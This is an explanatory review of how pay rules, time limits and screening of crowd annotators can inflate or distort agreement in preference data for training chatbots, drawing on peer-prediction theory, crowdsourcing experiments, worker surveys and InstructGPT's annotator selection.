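The calculation also assumes that the annotator knows she is in the minority. People often overestimate how many others share their opinions, which psychologists call the false-consensus effect. In a review of more than 25 payment rules, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2025) notes that output agreement can work better when people have this bias. An annotator who prefers B and wrongly believes that 60% of the others do too expects to earn more by answering honestly. If only half the dissenters know they are outnumbered, and all of those conform, the recorded split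 is 85–15 and agreement is about 75%.

Mistaken beliefs can also make people agree on an unpopular answer. If 60% of annotators prefer the shorter answer but all of them expect the others to choose the longer one, the bonus gives everyone a reason to choose the longer one.

### What the rule can reveal

Waggoner and Chen found that when players respond to the incentives of output agreement, it can reliably reveal only their common knowledge, which means things that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on. If two players can both recognise a dog in a picture but only one can recognise a dachshund, it is common knowledge that the picture shows a dog, but not that it shows a dachshund. Waggoner and Chen also proved that it is always an equilibrium for both players to give the best answer based on their common knowledge, meaning that neither could earn more by changing their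 answer alone.

When annotators compare chatbot answers, it is usually common knowledge among them that one answer is longer, has bullet points or refuses the request. An annotator's private taste is not common knowledge, and a false claim in the fourth paragraph may not be either, since some people will miss it.

No other payment rule can guarantee more than this without checking the answers or making assumptions about what people know. To see why, suppose one annotator understands the items well and the others learn nothing from looking at them. The others' reports can't vary with the item, so the report that earns the expert the most is the same for every item. She therefore has no financial reason to base her answers on what she has seen.

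Honest reporting can also break down when both people have useful information. In an annotation version of one of Waggoner and Chen's abstract examples, two annotators check chatbot answers for factual errors. Of the answers, 40% have no error, 35% have a subtle error that only the first annotator notices, and 25% have an obvious error that both notice. The first annotator can't tell which errors the second will miss. If both are honest, they agree on 65% of the answers.

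When the first annotator finds an error, there is a 58% chance (35/60) that the second has missed it. "No error" is therefore more likely to match, and the first annotator does best by always saying it. Once the second annotator realises this, she should always say it too, even when the error is obvious. They then agree on every answer, though 60% of the answers contain an error. Few people would reason this far ahead, but annotators could reach the same result by noticing which labels earn the bonus.

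Almost any rule that pays people by comparing their reports also has equilibria in which the reports carry no information. If everyone else always clicks the left-hand answer, an annotator who wants to match them should do the same.

### Agreeing on what is easy to see

A buyer would soon notice if every annotator clicked on the left. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) describes a way to coordinate that is harder to spot. Its main example is students grading one another's essays. A student can judge an essay's quality by reading it, which takes effort, or can glance at its length, formatting and grammatical errors. Other students can see these features just as quickly, so students can easily match one another's grades by relying on them.

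Suppose annotators earn 10 cents for each match, reading a pair of answers carefully costs them 3 cents' worth of effort, and careful annotators agree 58% of the time. Each then earns an average of 5.8 cents per pair, or 2.8 cents after effort. If they all choose the longer answer instead, they each earn 10 cents without reading. An annotator who returned to careful reading while the others kept choosing the longer answer, and who preferred that answer half the time, would net only 2 cents. Low piece rates can also encourage this shortcut by rewarding speed, but a matching bonus makes it pay more when other annotators use it too.

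Gao and colleagues prove that this problem affects every payment rule that relies only on annotators' reports and doesn't require the buyer to know in advance how the annotators' impressions are related. Careful and superficial judgements can produce the same pattern of reports, so the rule can't reward one without rewarding the other. If careful judgement takes effort, every such rule will have situations in which all the annotators would earn more by reporting something superficial.

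Four years earlier, Della Penna and Reid (2012), in *Crowd & Prejudice*, made a similar argument against software that estimates annotators' reliability from how well they agree. They imagine a professor who has teaching assistants grade exams and grades none herself. If the assistants expect to be judged by their agreement, and each suspects the others of favouring neat handwriting, they have a reason to favour it too, even if they know the subject. Unlike annotators in a consensus meeting, they can reach this agreement without talking to one another.

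Both papers recommend comparing some labels with trusted ones. Gao and colleagues suggest paying a fixed amount for most items and checking a random share p against a trusted evaluator. Suppose that careful annotators match the evaluator 80% of the time, those who pick the longer answer match 50% of the time, and a match on a checked pair pays 50 cents. Reading carefully is worth the 3 cents of effort if

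p × (0.8 − 0.5) × 50 > 3

so the buyer has to check more than 20% of pairs. If the buyer also pays 10 cents for matching another annotator on each unchecked pair, a careful reader surrounded by people who pick the longer answer loses 5 cents on every unchecked pair. The buyer must then check more than 40% of pairs to make reading worthwhile. Gao and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, adding payments for agreement never reduces the number of checks a buyer needs, for any of the rules of this kind that they knew of.

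Checks like these make sense when one answer contains an error. On a matter of taste, the trusted evaluator is just another person to match. An annotator who expects the evaluator to side with the majority faces the same choice as before.

### When the labels are coarser than the judgements

An annotator might have to give the same click whether they think one answer is far better than another or only slightly better. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, examine output agreement in this situation. In their main example, each person's impression of an item is a number with two parts, one shared by everyone and one personal, which both vary around zero by the same amount.

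Suppose a buyer wants annotators to label an answer "harmful" if their impression of its harm is above 0.1. An annotator with an impression of 0.11 should use the label. But on average, half of her impression is personal, so her best guess of another annotator's impression is about 0.055, which is below the threshold. She estimates about a 48% chance that the other annotator will say "harmful", so she is slightly more likely to earn the reward for agreeing if she doesn't use the label.

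If others with borderline impressions do the same, the threshold in practice might rise to 0.13. People just above 0.13 then face the same choice, so the threshold keeps rising until nobody labels anything harmful. A threshold slightly below zero drifts the other way, until annotators label everything harmful. A threshold of exactly zero is an equilibrium, but any small disturbance starts the drift. Annotators would agree on two-thirds of items if they kept to zero, and on all items at either extreme.

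The same could happen in preference work, if an annotator's impression measures how much better the longer answer is than the shorter one. The natural threshold is zero, but if annotators suspect one another of favouring longer answers in close cases, they could drift towards choosing the longer answer every time. This is a mathematical prediction, though, and it assumes people respond to very small differences in their chances of a match. An annotator with an impression of 0.11 improves their chance of a match by only about four percentage points by misreporting, so a mild dislike of lying might stop the drift.

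### Rewarding honest minority answers

Output agreement is the simplest form of peer prediction, a family of rules for paying people according to how their reports relate to other people's. More elaborate versions try to make honest reporting the best-paid choice even for someone who knows that she is in the minority. They rely on the fact that her own opinion may be evidence of how common that opinion is.

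In the original version, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published in 2005, the buyer treats each report as a forecast of what someone else will say and pays more for accurate forecasts. Suppose people who prefer A expect 18% of others to choose B, while people who prefer B expect 30%, and the buyer knows both figures. The buyer then treats a report of B as a forecast that another annotator has a 30% chance of choosing B, and a report of A as a forecast that the chance is 18%. An annotator who prefers B believes the chance is 30%, so she expects to earn more by reporting B, even though she thinks most people will say A. The incentive is weak. If the buyer deducts the squared error from a payment of 1, she expects to lose 0.210 by reporting B and 0.224 by reporting A. Buyers also rarely know these figures in advance, and later payment rules are designed to work without them.

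The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks people for their own answer and for their prediction of how others will answer. It rewards accurate predictions and also rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The score for an answer is

ln(actual share / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. If people predict that 20% will choose B and 30% do, everyone who chose B scores ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41. Those who chose A score ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. The method assumes that everyone starts with the same expectations, that the others answer honestly and that the pool is large, though later versions work with small groups.

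Correlated agreement compares annotators' labels across several items. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues developed it in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) from a rule that Dasgupta and Ghosh devised for tasks with two labels. An annotator gains a point if her label for an item matches another annotator's, and loses a point if her label for a second item matches the other annotator's label for a third. A match between labels for different items can only reflect how often the two annotators use each label, so if both always answer A, the points they gain and lose cancel out. The numerator of kappa uses a similar subtraction.

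Shnayder and colleagues extended the rule to tasks with more than two labels. Their version also gives credit for two different labels that occur together more often than chance would predict, as "joyful" and "happy" might for a picture of a face. They proved that no strategy pays more than honesty and that ignoring the items pays strictly less. The proof assumes that the items are independent and similar to one another, and that the buyer knows which labels go together or has enough data to find out.

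The Peer Truth Serum pays annotators more for matching a peer on a rarer answer. In *Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017), the buyer publishes a running tally of earlier reports. A match on answer x pays C/R(x), where C is a constant and R(x) is the share of earlier reports that gave x. If the tally is 80% A and 20% B, a match on A pays 1.25C and a match on B pays 5C. An annotator who expects 30% of the others to choose B would earn an average of 0.30 × 5C = 1.5C by answering B and 0.70 × 1.25C = 0.875C by answering A.

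All three rules compare B's popularity with a benchmark. For the Bayesian Truth Serum, the benchmark is the average prediction; for correlated agreement, it is how often annotators choose B on other items; and for the Peer Truth Serum, it is the published tally. The table shows what the dissenter gains or loses by reporting B instead of A if, in every row, she expects 30% of the others to choose B. Each row has its own unit, so only the signs are comparable between rows.

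| Payment rule | Benchmark for B is 20% | Benchmark for B is 30% | Benchmark for B is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Bayesian Truth Serum | +0.54 | 0 | −0.44 |
| Correlated agreement | +0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Peer Truth Serum | +0.63 | 0 | −0.42 |

An annotator who favors B gains by reporting it only if she thinks B is more popular than the benchmark suggests. For the Peer Truth Serum, Faltings and colleagues require that, after an annotator forms her own view, her estimate of how many others share it rises by a larger proportion than her estimate for any other answer. Output agreement requires her to believe that her own view is the most common one. A customer who dislikes a highly rated product will probably still think that most buyers are satisfied, but may suspect that dissatisfaction is more common than the ratings imply. That customer would have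 a reason to be honest under the Peer Truth Serum but not under output agreement.

The condition is less plausible for settled differences of taste. An annotator who has always liked short answers, and knows that most people don't, learns almost nothing about other people when she likes another short answer. She is in the middle column, where honesty earns her nothing extra. If she thinks a particular pair will draw even more people than usual to A, she is in the right-hand column, where she earns more by conforming under all the rules. The rules reward people for revealing that an opinion is more common than expected, but they don't protect minority opinions in general.

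They also rely on other annotators being honest. For example, if the published tally is far from what annotators believe, the Peer Truth Serum has equilibria in which everybody gives the same under-represented answer regardless of what they think. Faltings and colleagues point out that this still moves the tally towards the true distribution. That may be good enough for an opinion poll, but a preference dataset needs to record what annotators thought of each pair.

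None of the rules stops annotators from coordinating on superficial cues. If careful annotators agree on 58% of pairs and the longer answer is on the left half the time, correlated agreement pays them an average of 0.58 − 0.50 = 0.08 points per pair. Annotators who always choose the longer answer earn 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 points. The buyer could remove this advantage by recording each choice as "longer" or "shorter" instead of "left" or "right", since always choosing the longer answer would then earn nothing. But annotators could still coordinate on formatting or tone.

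### Experiments

Lehmann concludes that the evidence for these rules is too sparse and weak to recommend them yet, partly because most are hard to explain to the people they are meant to motivate. The review describes a 2014 experiment in which Gao, Mao, Chen and Adams had Mechanical Turk workers play a simple peer-prediction game many times. Each player received one of two signals and reported one of two answers, and the researchers showed the players what each combination of reports would pay. Players soon coordinated on untruthful reports that paid more. A comparison group on fixed pay was more truthful.

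The game made coordination unusually easy, because players could see the payments and had many rounds to learn. Answering honestly also took no effort, which favoured fixed pay. Annotators who have to read long answers and rarely find out how others voted might behave differently.

Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, compared social and financial incentive schemes on a task closer to annotation, content analysis in an online labour market. Workers did better than chance overall, but results varied considerably with task difficulty. Accuracy improved when the researchers combined a financial incentive with asking workers to think about how their peers would answer. The other schemes generally had weak effects, and workers in India did worse than workers in the US whatever the scheme.

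Workers who thought about their peers might have done better because they read more carefully, knowing that a careless answer was unlikely to match. They might also have replaced their own answer with the one they expected from others, which would raise their score whenever the others were right. Because the experiment scored answers against a key, anyone who sincerely disagreed with the key counted as wrong. It could therefore show a gain in accuracy, but not whether sincere dissent had disappeared. To detect suppressed dissent, researchers would need to ask people about matters of taste, with and without the bonus, and compare how often each answer appeared.

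The Peer Truth Serum has also done well on accuracy. Faltings, Jurca and colleagues (2014), in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, used it on Mechanical Turk to counter errors that many workers make in the same direction. For example, after ten similar questions whose answer is 100, people tend to overestimate the next answer if it is 50. They report that bonuses for uncommon answers corrected such biases and increased accuracy by up to 80%. A shared bias raises agreement on a wrong answer, so the bonuses may also have reduced artificial agreement.

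In experiments on the Bayesian Truth Serum, researchers usually tell people that honest answers will earn them the most and don't explain the scoring, so the results show the effect of that claim more than of the payment rule. Lehmann finds that the claim reliably makes answers more accurate. In the experiment by Shaw and colleagues, it worked better than a proper scoring rule, which pays people according to how close their answers come to the truth. But Lehmann warns that the claim may be untrue, since honesty maximises someone's pay only if the others are honest and the method's other assumptions hold.

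In one of these experiments, Barrage and Lee asked students to vote on donating money to a public good. When the vote was real, 40% voted to donate. When it was hypothetical, 81% said they would, presumably because they could look generous without giving any money. That figure fell to 66% among students who were told they would earn more by answering honestly. Two randomly chosen students would therefore have agreed about 69% of the time in the plain hypothetical vote, 55% of the time after the message about honesty and 52% of the time in the real vote. These estimates are approximate because the percentages are averages over two votes, but the incentive for honesty apparently removed most of the extra agreement in this experiment.

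## Time limits and output quotas

Careful judgement takes time, and employers often restrict that time or leave some of it unpaid. A hard timer closes the task after a set number of minutes. An estimated task time is how long the employer expects a task to take, and some employers pay for no more than that. A daily quota is the number of tasks an annotator must finish in a shift. A piece rate pays a fixed amount per task, so annotators can take longer but earn nothing for the extra minutes.

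### What slow work costs

Suppose an employer expects each comparison of two chatbot answers to take five minutes and aims to pay $15 an hour. That works out at $1.25 per comparison and 96 comparisons in an eight-hour day. The table shows what people working at different speeds would earn per hour worked. It assumes that anyone with a quota works until they finish it and can then go home.

| Rule | Takes 2.5 minutes | Takes 5 minutes | Takes 10 minutes |
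|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate: $1.25 per task | $30 | $15 | $7.50 |
| Estimated time: $15 an hour, for at most 5 minutes per task | $15 | $15 | $7.50 |
| Daily quota: $120 for 96 tasks | $30 | $15 | $7.50 |
| Hard timer: $1.25 per task, nothing after 5 minutes | $30 | $15 | $0 |

An annotator who takes twice the expected time loses half her hourly pay under the first three rules. Pay capped at the estimated time gives her little reason to finish in under five minutes because, unlike a piece rate, it doesn't reward fast work. To meet the quota, she would have to work 16 hours. If she stops after eight hours and is still paid $120, she keeps her $15 an hour, but she has done only 48 tasks and may lose the job. With the hard timer, she can earn the full $15 an hour by submitting an answer when she is halfway through reading.

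A more generous timer can still reduce an annotator's pay. Suppose it allows ten minutes, which is her average time per task, but half of her tasks take eight minutes and half take twelve. The long tasks expire unpaid after ten minutes, so she works 18 minutes for every $1.25 and earns about $4.17 an hour. If she could recognise the long tasks and skip them, she would earn about $9.38 an hour. The long tasks would then go disproportionately to people who skim.

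Workers can be fast without reading less. *Crowd worker strategies in relevance judgment tasks* (Maddalena, Roitero and Demartini, 2020) examined workers' clicks and keystrokes and found that experienced people used time-saving patterns that raised their hourly earnings. But efficient clicking doesn't shorten the reading itself. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021), people compared web pages that took more than 20 seconds each to read, and reading accounted for most of their time. A tight limit on such a task mainly reduces the time spent reading.

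### How haste affects agreement

Hurried annotators may make unrelated slips, which lowers agreement, or rely on the same visible features, which can raise it. A standard model from psychology, the drift-diffusion model, describes the first effect. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, apply it to preference data. In this model, a person's impression of two options fluctuates at random but drifts towards the one she prefers, at a speed v that reflects how strongly she prefers it. She makes her choice when the impression reaches a threshold, b, on either side. The probability that she chooses the option she prefers is

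P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2bv))

which is the Bradley-Terry formula with a score gap of 2bv. Echenique and colleagues don't study deadlines, but a lower threshold is a natural way to represent one, because a hurried person settles for less evidence. If an annotator would normally choose her preferred answer 90% of the time, halving her threshold reduces this to 75% and cuts her average decision time by more than two-thirds. Two such annotators would agree 62.5% of the time instead of 82%.

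In this model, early impressions are noisy but not biased, so haste can only push choices towards 50–50. Early impressions of chatbot answers are probably biased, since annotators can see length, headings and bullet points before reading. A deadline could then push annotators towards the same shortcut of judging answers by these features.

The effect of a short deadline should therefore depend on which two answers are being compared. A short deadline should lower agreement when the answers look alike and differ only in substance. It should raise agreement when the choice is a matter of taste but one answer looks more thorough. It should make little difference when one answer is a refusal or obvious gibberish.

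When an answer contains a hidden error, a deadline can lower or raise agreement, depending on how many annotators still notice the error. Suppose annotators reject the longer of two answers if they notice a false claim in it, and choose it otherwise. If the deadline lets only half of them notice, pairwise agreement falls to 50%. If the deadline is so short that only 10% notice, agreement is 82%, as high as if 90% had noticed, but most annotators now choose the answer with the false claim.

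### Experiments with limited time

The main experiments on time limits used tasks with known correct answers. *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (Lim, Larson and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 30 workers to see photographs of dogs for 100, 1,000 or 2,500 milliseconds. All of them had first passed an untimed test. They sorted 250 photographs into ten breeds, with no time limit for answering after each picture disappeared. Average accuracy was 88.3% at 100 milliseconds, 97.8% at 1,000 and 96.0% at 2,500, counting two similar terriers as one breed.

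The researchers also measured agreement indirectly. They repeatedly drew three workers from the same group and kept the photographs on which enough of them named the same breed. An average of 161 photographs remained at 100 milliseconds, 212 at 1,000 and 203 at 2,500. These figures probably count unanimous votes. The researchers describe the threshold as a two-thirds majority, but workers this accurate would have produced two matching votes on nearly every photograph.

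Lim and colleagues wanted to know whether hurried workers would use the same quick rule and so agree on wrong answers. They rarely did. Even in the 100-millisecond group, 99.6% of the labels that passed the threshold were correct, which suggests most mistakes were scattered. This fits the random-slip account, though the groups had only ten people each. Also, a brief glimpse of a dog gives people less information but, unlike the length of a chatbot answer, doesn't offer them an easy alternative to the right answer.

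In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016) made people label images much faster than they would choose to. Workers watched a stream of images, each shown for 100 milliseconds, and pressed a key when they saw a target such as a dog or a person riding a motorcycle. The researchers told them they would miss some. Each worker saw the images in a different order, and software combined five workers' delayed key presses to work out which images they had meant.

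In the comparison group, three people labelled each image at their own pace, taking about 1.7 seconds each. In both conditions, 97% of the images labelled as targets were targets. The fast method took about a tenth of the working time but found 81% of all the targets, compared with 96% for the slower one. Similarly, workers who saw 105-word articles for two seconds each found 81% of those on a given topic, compared with 94% for people who took about 14 seconds per article.

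Krishna and colleagues didn't report agreement between workers, but their results suggest that workers made some errors individually and shared others. When the target was people eating breakfast, some workers reacted to bowls of cereal and others to eggs. Doubling the number of workers to ten raised the share of targets found to 96%, which couldn't have happened if everyone had missed the same images. But 72% of the missed targets were unusual examples of their category. Haste therefore seems to have made workers more likely to agree on the wrong answer for unusual examples, such as an odd-looking dog.

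*Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues, 2016) reports the experiments closest to reading chatbot answers. Crowd workers in the US and India rated how relevant news articles were to a search topic, on a four-level scale. Maddalena's doctoral thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, describes the answer key, which consisted of labels from six master's students who had already judged the articles. The key was partly a matter of opinion, since its kappa with an earlier set of official judgments was between 0.55 and 0.77, depending on how the researchers reduced the four levels to two.

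With no time limit, workers took a median of about 13 seconds per article. Their majority labels agreed with the answer key at a kappa of 0.50 in the US and 0.47 in India. When the same articles disappeared after 15 seconds, kappa was 0.49 in the US and 0.50 in India, so the limit made little difference to agreement with the key.

In the final experiment, workers had to look at each article for a fixed time and couldn't move on early. The researchers kept the total viewing time across workers at about 150 seconds per article, so shorter viewing times allowed more workers to rate each one. They tested ten viewing times, six of which appear here. They measured agreement among workers with an intraclass correlation, which is near 0 if the ratings are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

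| Seconds per article | Workers per article | Agreement among workers | Kappa with key, US | Kappa with key, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 15 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 16.7 | 9 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 25 | 6 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 30 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 3 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

This experiment is the most direct evidence on time limits and agreement, and it suggests that short limits lead to random mistakes, which lower agreement. Agreement was between 0.25 and 0.31 at every time limit below 17 seconds and highest at 50 seconds. However, the trend is uneven, and the experiment covered only five search topics.

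As viewing time rose from 30 to 50 seconds, US workers agreed more with each other, but their majority labels matched the key less well. This drop is weak evidence because a majority of three is less reliable than a majority of five. When the researchers used three workers at every viewing time, the match with the key levelled off after about 30 seconds.

### Response times in preference research

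No known published experiment randomises the time allowed for comparing chatbot answers. The relevant studies from 2025 and 2026 record or model how long people take, so they can't show what effect a deadline would have.

In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) reasoned that people choose faster when they have a strong preference. Using the times recorded in MultiPref, they ranked each annotator's choices by speed and trained a reward model to give larger score gaps to the faster ones. The model performed poorly, and they suspect that the recorded times were misleading because MultiPref annotators also had to rate several aspects of the answers and justify their choices.

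The same method worked better when Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement among the four annotators instead of speed. The reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a test of such models, rose by 3 percentage points. This shows that agreement in MultiPref carries useful information, but artificial agreement could mislead the model. If annotators agreed on a pair because they were all in a hurry and chose the longer answer, the method would treat their agreement as a strong preference and widen the gap between the two answers' scores.

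Echenique and colleagues also use speed as a sign of strong preference. They tested their method on simulated data and on people's choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. They recommend that developers record response times, which most preference datasets lack. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) relies on the same link between speed and preference. Deadlines would weaken that link, since an annotator who answers just before a three-minute limit may have run out of time.

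People also naturally work at very different speeds. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators each compared 60 pairs of 450-word stories, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. The researchers kept the labels of one very fast annotator, a professional reader, after checking that those labels didn't distort the overall result. A limit of three minutes per pair would have made little difference to the fastest annotator but cut the slowest one's usual time by more than half.

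### Deadlines in commercial work

Internal documents described in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) gave contractors as little as three minutes to audit an answer from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Some tasks concerned medication doses or state laws. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, three minutes is just enough to read two answers as long as the 356-word necklace answer, with no time to check anything.

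Under the instructions, raters also had to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a quick web search, and they didn't need to do a rigorous fact check to judge helpfulness. Raters following these rules could easily agree on a well-presented answer that contains a hidden error, although Alba's report has no data on agreement. Google said that some of the workers may have been rating qualities such as tone and presentation, and that their ratings didn't directly affect the model's output. It also disputed a worker's account of automated warnings for exceeding time targets.

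Alba also describes a looser quota. Accenture workers wrote sample responses for Bard, and people familiar with the project said the workers' job was to submit as many as possible each day.

A later survey suggests that time pressure remained common. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15 of them, conducted between April and July 2025. Their median pay was $15 an hour. Of the respondents, 69% had to meet estimated task times, and more than half of that group said the estimates were often too short for accurate work. More than 60% had at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it on because of a short estimate, and 33% did so frequently every week.

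Workers described several of the pay rules above in interviews. A worker at the vendor Telus described having five minutes to check a YouTube video that might last three hours, and said that someone who took ten minutes would be paid for only five. A former worker at the platform Outlier described tasks that expired after an hour and paid nothing. On one project, workers had two hours to provoke a model into misbehaving and earned nothing if they failed. A contractor on Google projects at GlobalLogic reported fact-checking all day with five minutes per task.

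These figures can't show how common such conditions are across the industry. TechEquity, an advocacy group, and AWU-CWA, a union that represents workers at Google's parent company, sponsored the survey. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then circulated it on social media and through worker networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to respond. They also told respondents in the questionnaire, *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, that one aim was to support organisations that build worker power. The respondents also included content moderators and writers. The report gives the share of independent contractors as 23% in one place and 19% in another.

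The survey is better evidence that certain pay rules exist, because the interviewees describe them in detail and one credible account is enough to show that. It didn't examine anyone's labels, so it provides no evidence about agreement among annotators.

### When limits remove only wasted time

A time limit can also be good for both sides. Maddalena and colleagues conclude that limits can reduce costs "with no loss in quality", and that 25 to 30 seconds per article produced the best judgments. Workers with unlimited time may get distracted or keep puzzling over an item they will get wrong anyway. In an older set of untimed image labels that Lim and colleagues analysed, 2,425 of 2,543 people spent longer on average on the images they got wrong than on those they got right. But people naturally spend longer on hard images, and they might have done even worse without the extra time.

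Lim and colleagues also argue that time limits can make pay fairer. When employers pay a flat fee based on an estimated time, workers who need longer can earn less than the intended hourly wage. If everyone spends about the same time on a task, they all earn about the same hourly rate.

These arguments apply best to limits like the ones in the experiments. Maddalena and colleagues chose theirs after observing how long people took without one, and workers in both studies could still answer after the item had disappeared. Lim and colleagues warn that a task shouldn't expire without payment, as the Outlier tasks did. The savings also depend on the material, since thirty seconds may be enough to see what a news article is about but not to find a false claim in a long chatbot answer.

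Lim and colleagues recommend letting people finish early, because four people in their slowest group complained about having to wait. But in experiments by Maddalena and colleagues, US workers who had to look at an article for the full 30 seconds had a higher kappa with the key (0.61) than those who could move on sooner (0.47). The difference was smaller in India (0.50 and 0.48), and the comparison is between separate experiments, so the benefit is uncertain. A minimum viewing time might still be worth testing for chatbot answers, since it would reduce the time an annotator could save by looking only at length.

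## Qualification tests, test questions and the removal of workers

Pay and time limits affect agreement by changing how people work. Screening can raise agreement even if everyone works as before, because it changes whose labels end up in the dataset. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, requesters can screen workers at four points. They can open a task only to people with a high approval rate, the share of past work that requesters accepted. They can set an entry test and admit only those who score well. During the task, they can mix in test questions with known answers, and reward, warn or dismiss people based on their answers. Finally, they can compare everyone's labels and drop those of people who often differ from the majority.

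All four methods can remove people who aren't reading, but they can also remove people who read carefully and disagree.

### Approval rates

Many requesters require an approval rate of 99%. A worker with 5,000 finished tasks can have 50 rejections and still qualify, while a worker with 50 tasks drops to 98% after a single rejection. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023) reports a complaint from a workers' forum that the 99% threshold discriminates against newer workers more than bad ones. The arithmetic supports the complaint, but the paper's survey of Mechanical Turk workers doesn't test it. The survey was open only to people with approval rates of at least 97% and at least 100 finished tasks, so the workers most affected by thresholds couldn't take part.

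The survey's median respondent considered 98% a reasonable approval rate to require. Most respondents (56%) called it unreasonable to require the Masters qualification, a badge for workers with strong records. Mechanical Turk had reportedly stopped issuing it in 2019, so a requester who requires it excludes everyone who joined later.

Huang and colleagues didn't compare the labels of people above and below a threshold, so the effect on agreement is unknown. A threshold may exclude workers from one requester's tasks because their answers didn't match what other requesters expected. If a careful worker has 0.5% of her tasks rejected for real mistakes and another 1% because her answers weren't the expected ones, her approval rate is 98.5%. She can then no longer take tasks that require 99%, even from a requester who wants a range of opinions.

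Thresholds also let in many careless workers. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) limited their entry test to workers with an approval rate of at least 99% and more than 1,000 approved tasks. Of the 200 who took it, 62 failed an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the question and select particular answers.

### What an entry test selects for

The effect of an entry test depends on its questions. Suppose a requester tests applicants on ten pairs of chatbot answers that people disagree about, and marks them against her own choices. She tends to favour the more detailed answer, as do 60% of applicants, who match her choices on 85% of such pairs. The other 40% judge mainly by tone and match her choices on half.

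With a pass mark of 8 out of 10, the requester admits 82% of the applicants who favour detail and 5.5% of those who judge by tone. The share who judge by tone falls from 40% of the applicants to about 4% of the people she hires. A random applicant would have matched her key on 71% of contested pairs (0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.5), and a random annotator from the hired group matches it on 83.5%. If annotators choose independently, the agreement between two of them is

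before the test: 0.71² + 0.29² ≈ 59%

after the test: 0.835² + 0.165² ≈ 72%

If the requester's preferred answer appears equally often on the left and the right, kappa rises from 0.18 to 0.45 even though nobody has changed a judgement. A reward model would fit a gap of 1.62 in favour of that answer instead of 0.90. The extra agreement is artificial because it would disappear if the requester admitted everyone from the same pool.

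An applicant who scores 5 out of 10 on this test may be judging by tone or clicking at random, since both methods match the answer key half the time. A test on factual errors distinguishes the two. The table covers 100 applicants, of whom 20 click at random and the rest have the same mix of tastes as before. Its figures are based on the assumption that careful people identify the false answer 95% of the time, whatever their taste.

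| | Applicants | Pass a test on factual errors | Pass a test on contested pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, favour detail | 48 | 47 | 39 |
| Careful, judge by tone | 32 | 32 | 2 |
| Click at random | 20 | 1 | 1 |

Both tests remove nearly all the random clickers, but only the test on contested pairs also removes workers who hold a particular viewpoint. Real factual tests are less neutral than the factual test here, because some workers will lack the background knowledge to spot the errors, and their tastes may also differ from those of the workers who pass.

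Zhang, Mille and colleagues included both kinds of question in a test that asked workers to judge summaries of three documents on six qualities. Some qualities, such as grammar, have fairly clear answers. The researchers considered the most subjective quality to be whether a summary captures the most important information. They used their own ratings as the answer key. Only 26 of the 200 workers scored well enough to continue, and 12 of those finished a further hour of rating. The first test paid $1 for about half an hour, which probably also affected who bothered to do it well.

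The selection had a large effect on agreement in a later task, in which workers compared summaries with a reference text. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 among the eight selected workers who finished, compared with 0.08 among 276 workers who hadn't gone through the selection. On 50 questions, the correlation between the selected workers' answers and expert judgements was 0.03. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the workers' answers may have matched the experts' judgements fairly well or tended to go against them. The researchers acknowledge that their procedure produces high agreement but doesn't guarantee correct answers.

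They also had three language researchers do the hour of rating. The highest kappa between any two researchers was 0.27, and the highest between any two workers was 0.55. This comparison favors the workers, because 12 workers form 66 pairs and three researchers form only three. Even so, people who have all passed the same test against the same answer key might well agree more than independent experts do, without being better judges.

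### How OpenAI chose annotators for InstructGPT

OpenAI chose the contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, partly for their agreement with its own researchers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how the company selected about 40 people from Upwork, a freelancing site, and the vendor Scale AI. It wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at recognising harmful text.

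The researchers judged candidates on four criteria. They labelled which prompts and answers in a test set were sensitive, for example because they were toxic, sexual or political, and measured how often each candidate agreed with their labels. They also compared each candidate's ranking of model answers with their own. They had candidates write responses to delicate prompts and scored these out of 7. Finally, they asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so the researchers used this question to help cover a broad range of topics and groups. They made the final choice subjectively, with soft cut-offs of 75% agreement on flagging and on rankings, and 6 out of 7 for writing.

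The cut-off for rankings was demanding, given that researchers in an earlier project on summaries had agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Some candidates who fell short were surely careless, but others may have ranked answers thoughtfully by different standards. The question about cultural groups, by contrast, tended to make the team more varied.

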